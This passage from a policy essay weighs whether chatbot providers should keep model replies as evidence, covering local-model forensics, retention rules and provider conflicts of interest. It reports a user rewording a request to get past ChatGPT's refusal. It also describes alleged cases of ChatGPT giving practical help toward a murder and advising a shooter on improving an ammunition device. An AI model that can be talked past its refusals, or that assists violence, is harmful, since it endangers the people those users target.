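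The recovered email is authentic in that ChatGPT wrote it, but it is only part of the exchange. ChatGPT had refused at first, and the user reworded his request to get around the refusal. The published findings don't mention recovering that refusal, and a jury that saw only the email would not learn about it or the rewording.

### Models with no provider log

When people download a model and run it themselves, no company holds a log. Murtuza tested the August 2025 versions of three popular programs for doing this on Windows and Linux. He ran ten scripted prompts through each program and examined the disk after a normal shutdown.

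| Program and how the user ran it | User messages on disk | Replies on disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All | All |
| Ollama, typing commands | All | None in the history file |
| Ollama, through another program | None in the history file | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, message included in the launch command | All | None in the command history |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | None | None |

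LM Studio also kept times, model names and settings, so it came close to a complete record. Like many police summaries, Ollama's history file preserves what the user asked but omits every answer. Its server log may contain replies, but only if the user has turned on detailed logging. For an interactive llama.cpp chat, the computer's memory may be the only source.

Murtuza suggests that a suspect's choice of program could indicate awareness of forensic methods. This is weak evidence, because many people choose llama.cpp for being fast, free and able to run on modest computers, regardless of the traces it leaves.

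One advantage of local models for investigators is that the model is usually still on the disk. Ollama keeps a list of SHA-256 hashes that identifies exactly which model the user downloaded. An expert can run that model repeatedly without worrying that a provider has changed it. If the settings and earlier messages also survive, the expert can estimate how often the model would have given a warning, although the original reply is lost.

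Authenticity is harder to establish. LM Studio saves chats as ordinary text files, which the computer's owner can edit. An examiner can compare the creation time in a file's name with other records on the machine, but no provider has a copy to check the words against. Murtuza recommends that the makers of these programs link log entries with hashes. That would expose a careless edit, but an owner who controls the program could alter a reply and recompute every hash after it. VCT prevents this by requiring the server's signature, but a model on the user's own computer has no outside server to sign the record.

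## Arguments for and against a duty to preserve replies

Even a complete, signed record cannot help a defendant once the provider has deleted it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep saved chats until the user deletes them, so a legal duty to preserve replies would mainly affect deleted chats, temporary chats and chats that expire under an employer's settings. So far the public dispute has mostly been about particular cases, in which families and publishers ask for specific logs and privacy groups object to specific court orders. However, most of the premises for a general argument on each side can be found in their statements.

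### The case for a duty

1. A user's words often depend on the replies for their meaning.
2. A record of the user's words alone can mislead a court.
3. Nobody can regenerate a lost reply.
4. Only the provider can keep replies reliably.
5. So the law should require the provider to keep them.

The first premise claims only that replies often matter. A user's "Yes, exactly" can't be understood without the reply before it, but Ryan Schaefer's admission that he had been smashing windshields is clear without ChatGPT's answer. Steve Haney, Jonathan Rinderknecht's lawyer, doubts that even a user's own words prove much. He told Levenson that "ChatGPT logs are neither a confession nor a crime scene". That is a reason to exclude the messages, not to store more of the conversation, but judges do admit such messages.

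A defense lawyer can also tell jurors that the replies are missing, and the jurors may count that against the prosecution. But many cases end in guilty pleas, and judges often rule on warrants and detention before the defense has studied the chats. OpenAI has itself argued that extracts mislead. In the Raine case, OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the parents had used "selective portions of [their son's] chats that require more context" and that the court should have "the full picture". A defendant could make the same argument if prosecutors presented only his side of the chats.

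One objection to the third premise is that rerunning the model many times can show what it was likely to write, which may sometimes be all a court needs. But relying on reruns would only replace a duty to keep replies with a duty to keep old models and everything the user typed before each reply, which would be no better for privacy.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because users can keep their own copies. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Valerie Foushee, would require providers to give users their logs on request, including replies, in a format that people and machines can read. But someone who doesn't expect an accusation has little reason to save a model's refusal, and a defendant in jail may be unable to log in. Users can also alter their copies. Although providers lose data too, their copies are usually better evidence.

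Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that losing replies does more harm than keeping them would. The law doesn't require a bartender to write down what customers say in case one of them commits a crime. It does require American banks to keep many records for five years and phone companies to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months, but those records show payments and phone numbers, not what people said. A duty to keep private conversations would go much further. Supporters can answer that a phone company only carries other people's words, whereas a provider's software writes half of the conversation, which makes the provider more like a pharmacy that has to keep records of the controlled drugs it dispenses.

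Victims' families come closest to endorsing the duty. Erik Soelberg, whose father, Stein-Erik, killed Erik's grandmother, says in Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) that the companies "have to answer for their decisions". It would be hard to hold them accountable without the full logs of his father's chats.

Defense lawyers have mixed interests, because preserved replies help some clients but can help convict others. Haney asked the court to exclude some of the ChatGPT evidence, while the defense organizations in the Ayon-Urbano case wanted easier access to other people's messages. Prosecutors need a new duty least, because they can already ask a provider to preserve a conversation. But they also rely on replies. Florida's attorney general relied entirely on what ChatGPT had written in accusing it of giving a gunman "significant advice".

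### The case against a duty

1. Most users are never suspects.
2. Stored conversations invite surveillance, breaches and self-censorship.
3. Replies reveal what the user asked.
4. Existing rules already protect fair trials.
5. So the law should not require providers to keep replies.

The first premise is true. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* objects that the order to save deleted chats affected users "who have nothing to do with the lawsuit". More than a billion people use the company's models each week, so the 146 government requests for content it received in the first half of 2026 amount to roughly one for every seven million users. The proportion of users who are suspects is higher, since police often take chats from phones, but still tiny.

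The rarity of prosecutions doesn't by itself defeat the case for a duty. Most bank customers are never suspects either, and banks keep records because nobody knows in advance whose will matter. The numbers are more useful for measuring the burden of a duty. While the preservation order in the Times case was in force, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put ChatGPT's traffic at more than a billion user messages a day. At that rate, two years of traffic would be over 730 billion messages, plus the replies. Companies would store much of this anyway, but a duty would add the chats that people had deleted or marked as temporary, which are probably the ones they most wanted to keep private.

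There is good evidence that stored conversations attract demands for disclosure. Pfefferkorn sums up the pattern as "if you keep it, they will come". OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Civil litigants ask for far more. By OpenAI's account, the publishers suing it wanted 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, before they won access to 20 million. OpenAI argued that the publishers had conceded that at least 99.99 percent of the logs were irrelevant, but Judge Wang found that they had not, according to MediaPost. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

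Pressure on companies can also lead them to watch their users more closely. Techdirt, a technology-policy site, argues that the Raines' lawsuit led OpenAI to announce its policy of reviewing threatening chats and referring some to police. A duty to keep replies would not require anyone to read them, but a company that has stored a threat for two years may worry that a court will ask why nobody read it.

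A warrant requirement does not protect chat logs against a breach. Techdirt reports that the security company Wiz found an openly accessible database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. People with authorized access can also be a concern. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

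Self-censorship is harder to demonstrate. EFF warns that without privacy protections people would hesitate to use chatbots to learn or seek help, and gives "how to escape an abusive relationship" as an example of a sensitive prompt. That is plausible, but people have kept confiding in chatbots through months of publicized prosecutions, and anyone who stopped would be hard to count.

Lawmakers could respond by limiting how companies and police use stored chats. A model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) would restrict the use of chat logs for targeted advertising. Foushee's bill would ban the sale of logs and generally limit retention to five years. It would also require government agencies to get a warrant under the federal wiretap statute, which means police must normally show that other methods have failed, are unlikely to succeed or would be too dangerous.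 These limits would do more to reduce surveillance than to reduce the risk of breaches, which grows with every chat a company keeps. Sam Altman took a middle position on a podcast, saying he was "very afraid" of government surveillance through chat logs but would accept some loss of privacy "for collective safety".

The third premise is a good objection to keeping replies without the questions, but a much weaker one to keeping both, because a reply usually reveals little that the user's message hasn't. A reply can still reveal more, for example when a user lists her symptoms without mentioning pregnancy and the chatbot suggests that she may be pregnant.

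The fourth premise is compatible with targeted preservation. EFF acknowledges that "appropriately tailored orders to preserve evidence are common in litigation", and it objected to the order in the Times case because it covered nearly everyone. But orders, preservation letters and the rule of completeness all fail if the reply is already gone when someone invokes them. That is a good reason to change the law, but not necessarily to store everybody's chats. Congress could let defense lawyers send binding preservation requests, as government agencies already can, without affecting users who haven't been accused of anything.

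### When the provider holds evidence against itself

Some replies that would help an accused user would embarrass the company whose software wrote them.

| Reply | Likely effect on the user's defense | Likely effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A warning the user ignored | Harmful, because it shows knowledge | Helpful |
| A refusal the user accepted | Helpful, because it suggests he stopped | Helpful |
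| A false assurance that a dose is safe | Helpful, because it suggests he didn't know the danger | Harmful |
| Encouragement or practical help | Mixed: it may reduce blame but prove planning | Harmful |

The user's and the provider's interests conflict most when a reply gave the user a false assurance, because the user may need that reply to avoid a murder conviction while the provider would be better off without it. A reply that gave practical help can hurt both. A November 2026 lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband. If that is true, the plan is evidence against her and against OpenAI.

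OpenAI has relied on replies when they supported its case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that a "full reading" of Adam Raine's chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. The replies in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are likely to reflect less well on the company. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the attacker had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. OpenAI fought to keep her logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue" and allowed only narrow redactions.

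The contrast between the two cases is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it first appears. OpenAI also filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, and his family chose to make most of them public. The company has therefore sought secrecy both for replies it relied on and for replies that may hurt it, which is consistent with a real concern for privacy. Sealing a log also doesn't destroy it, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs already had the logs in their case. But OpenAI's privacy arguments in that case were weak. Corley noted that neither the Canadian police nor the British Columbia government had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, a finding that could help defendants who want a witness's conversations.

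OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

The publishers make more serious accusations in their motion for sanctions in the copyright case (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them, and continued deleting conversations after the court ordered it to stop. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness swore that the company could not search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI had already searched some logs for the examples of copying in the newspaper's complaint. When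 OpenAI first produced the 20 million conversations, they contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable".

OpenAI responded in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were attacking routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute shows how much an opponent depends on a provider's account of what the provider can find. Well-funded publishers needed two years of litigation and a second deposition to challenge that account, so a court-appointed defense lawyer looking for one reply would have little chance of doing the same.

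Lawmakers can impose a duty to preserve replies despite the conflict of interest. American corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so the law can require them to keep records that may be used against them. But the conflict should affect how lawmakers write the duty. Automatic deletion after 30 days is fairly safe from manipulation because it erases the model's warnings and its false assurances alike. A rule that lets employees choose which conversations are important enough to keep would be much riskier.

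### Five rules and three invented users

Lawmakers could choose among at least five rules:

1. The provider keeps every message and reply for a fixed time, here two years, even if the user deletes them.
2. The provider keeps each reply exactly as long as the message it answers.
3. The provider preserves both sides of a conversation once it receives a request or its software raises a safety flag.
4. The provider keeps only hashes, and the user keeps the text.
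5. Prosecutors can't use a user's messages if they left out replies that were available to them.

Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether her father can take a sleeping pill with his painkillers. The chatbot wrongly says that the combination is safe. She deletes the chat that evening, and her father dies. Four months later, detectives find a text to her sister that contains her question but not the chatbot's answer.

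A warehouse manager uses his work account to ask how to switch off an alarm without alerting the security company. The chatbot refuses and warns that this could be a crime. He types, "Fair enough, thanks." His employer's settings erase the chat after 90 days. A year later, burglars disable the alarm, and prosecutors charge him with helping them. They rely on records from workplace monitoring software, which captured only what he typed, so he seems to be thanking the chatbot for instructions.

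A novelist asks how her villain might poison a reservoir. Safety software flags the chat, an employee decides it is research for a book, and the novelist deletes it.

| Rule | Daughter | Manager | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed two years | Answer survives | Refusal survives | Chat stays in storage for two years |
| Equal periods | Both sides disappear | Both sides disappear from the provider | No extra storage |
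| Request or flag | Answer lost unless software flagged it | Refusal lost unless software flagged it | Chat stays in storage because of the flag |
| Hashes only | Hash is useless without the text | Works if he saved a copy | Provider keeps no readable text |
| Bar on partial use | No effect, because the answer is gone | No effect, because the refusal is gone | No extra storage |

Only the fixed period reliably helps both the daughter and the manager, but it overrides every user's deletions, including the novelist's. A shorter period would be less intrusive, but six months would save only the daughter's answer, not the manager's refusal. Unless state privacy laws made an exception, the rule would also conflict with the right to delete personal data, which EFF says 19 states protect.

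The equal-periods rule is modest because it allows whole conversations to be deleted. It would stop a company from storing messages while discarding the replies. It would also help the manager if it applied to his employer, whose monitoring software would then have to record the replies or stop recording his messages. Foushee's bill comes close to this rule because its five-year limit and right to deletion cover both messages and replies. But the deletion clause has no exception for investigations, so a suspect could use it to erase both.

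A rule triggered by flags would mostly affect innocent people, because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 20 of them are planning violence. If the software flags 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it flags about 1,018 people, and 98 percent of them are innocent. The provider could delete a chat soon after a reviewer clears it, as with the novelist's, but then a company employee would decide which evidence survives. Keeping every flagged chat for a short, fixed period would avoid that. Requests are a better trigger, provided that defendants can make them too. But a request would come too late for the daughter and the manager, who had no reason to make one while the replies still existed.

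Keeping only hashes of replies protects the novelist best and prevents the provider from rewriting a reply undetected. The provider would need to mix a secret random number into each hash, because otherwise anyone with the hash of a short reply could guess "Yes" and check whether it matched. The user would store that number with the text. The larger problem is that the user has to keep the text. The manager had no reason to save a refusal, and a guilty user would save only the replies that helped him.

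The bar on partial use does not help any of the three, but it addresses a different problem, investigators' failure to collect replies that were available to them. In the café owner's case, the detective photographed three messages but not the chatbot's replies, which were on the same phone. If the bar counted a reply as available whenever police could have copied it along with the messages, prosecutors couldn't use those photographs alone. The bar could also apply to the affidavits and detention motions that the rule of completeness doesn't cover.

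Prosecutors could fairly object that they might lose a confession over a clerical mistake. The rule should therefore let them supply an omitted reply. If the reply no longer exists, a judge could admit messages that are clear without it, such as Schaefer's admission, and exclude those that aren't, such as "Yes, exactly".

Combining this bar with preservation requests from defendants would require very little extra storage and few decisions by the provider. But the daughter would still not have the answer she relied on. To save it, the provider would have to keep chats that millions of other people had also chosen to delete.
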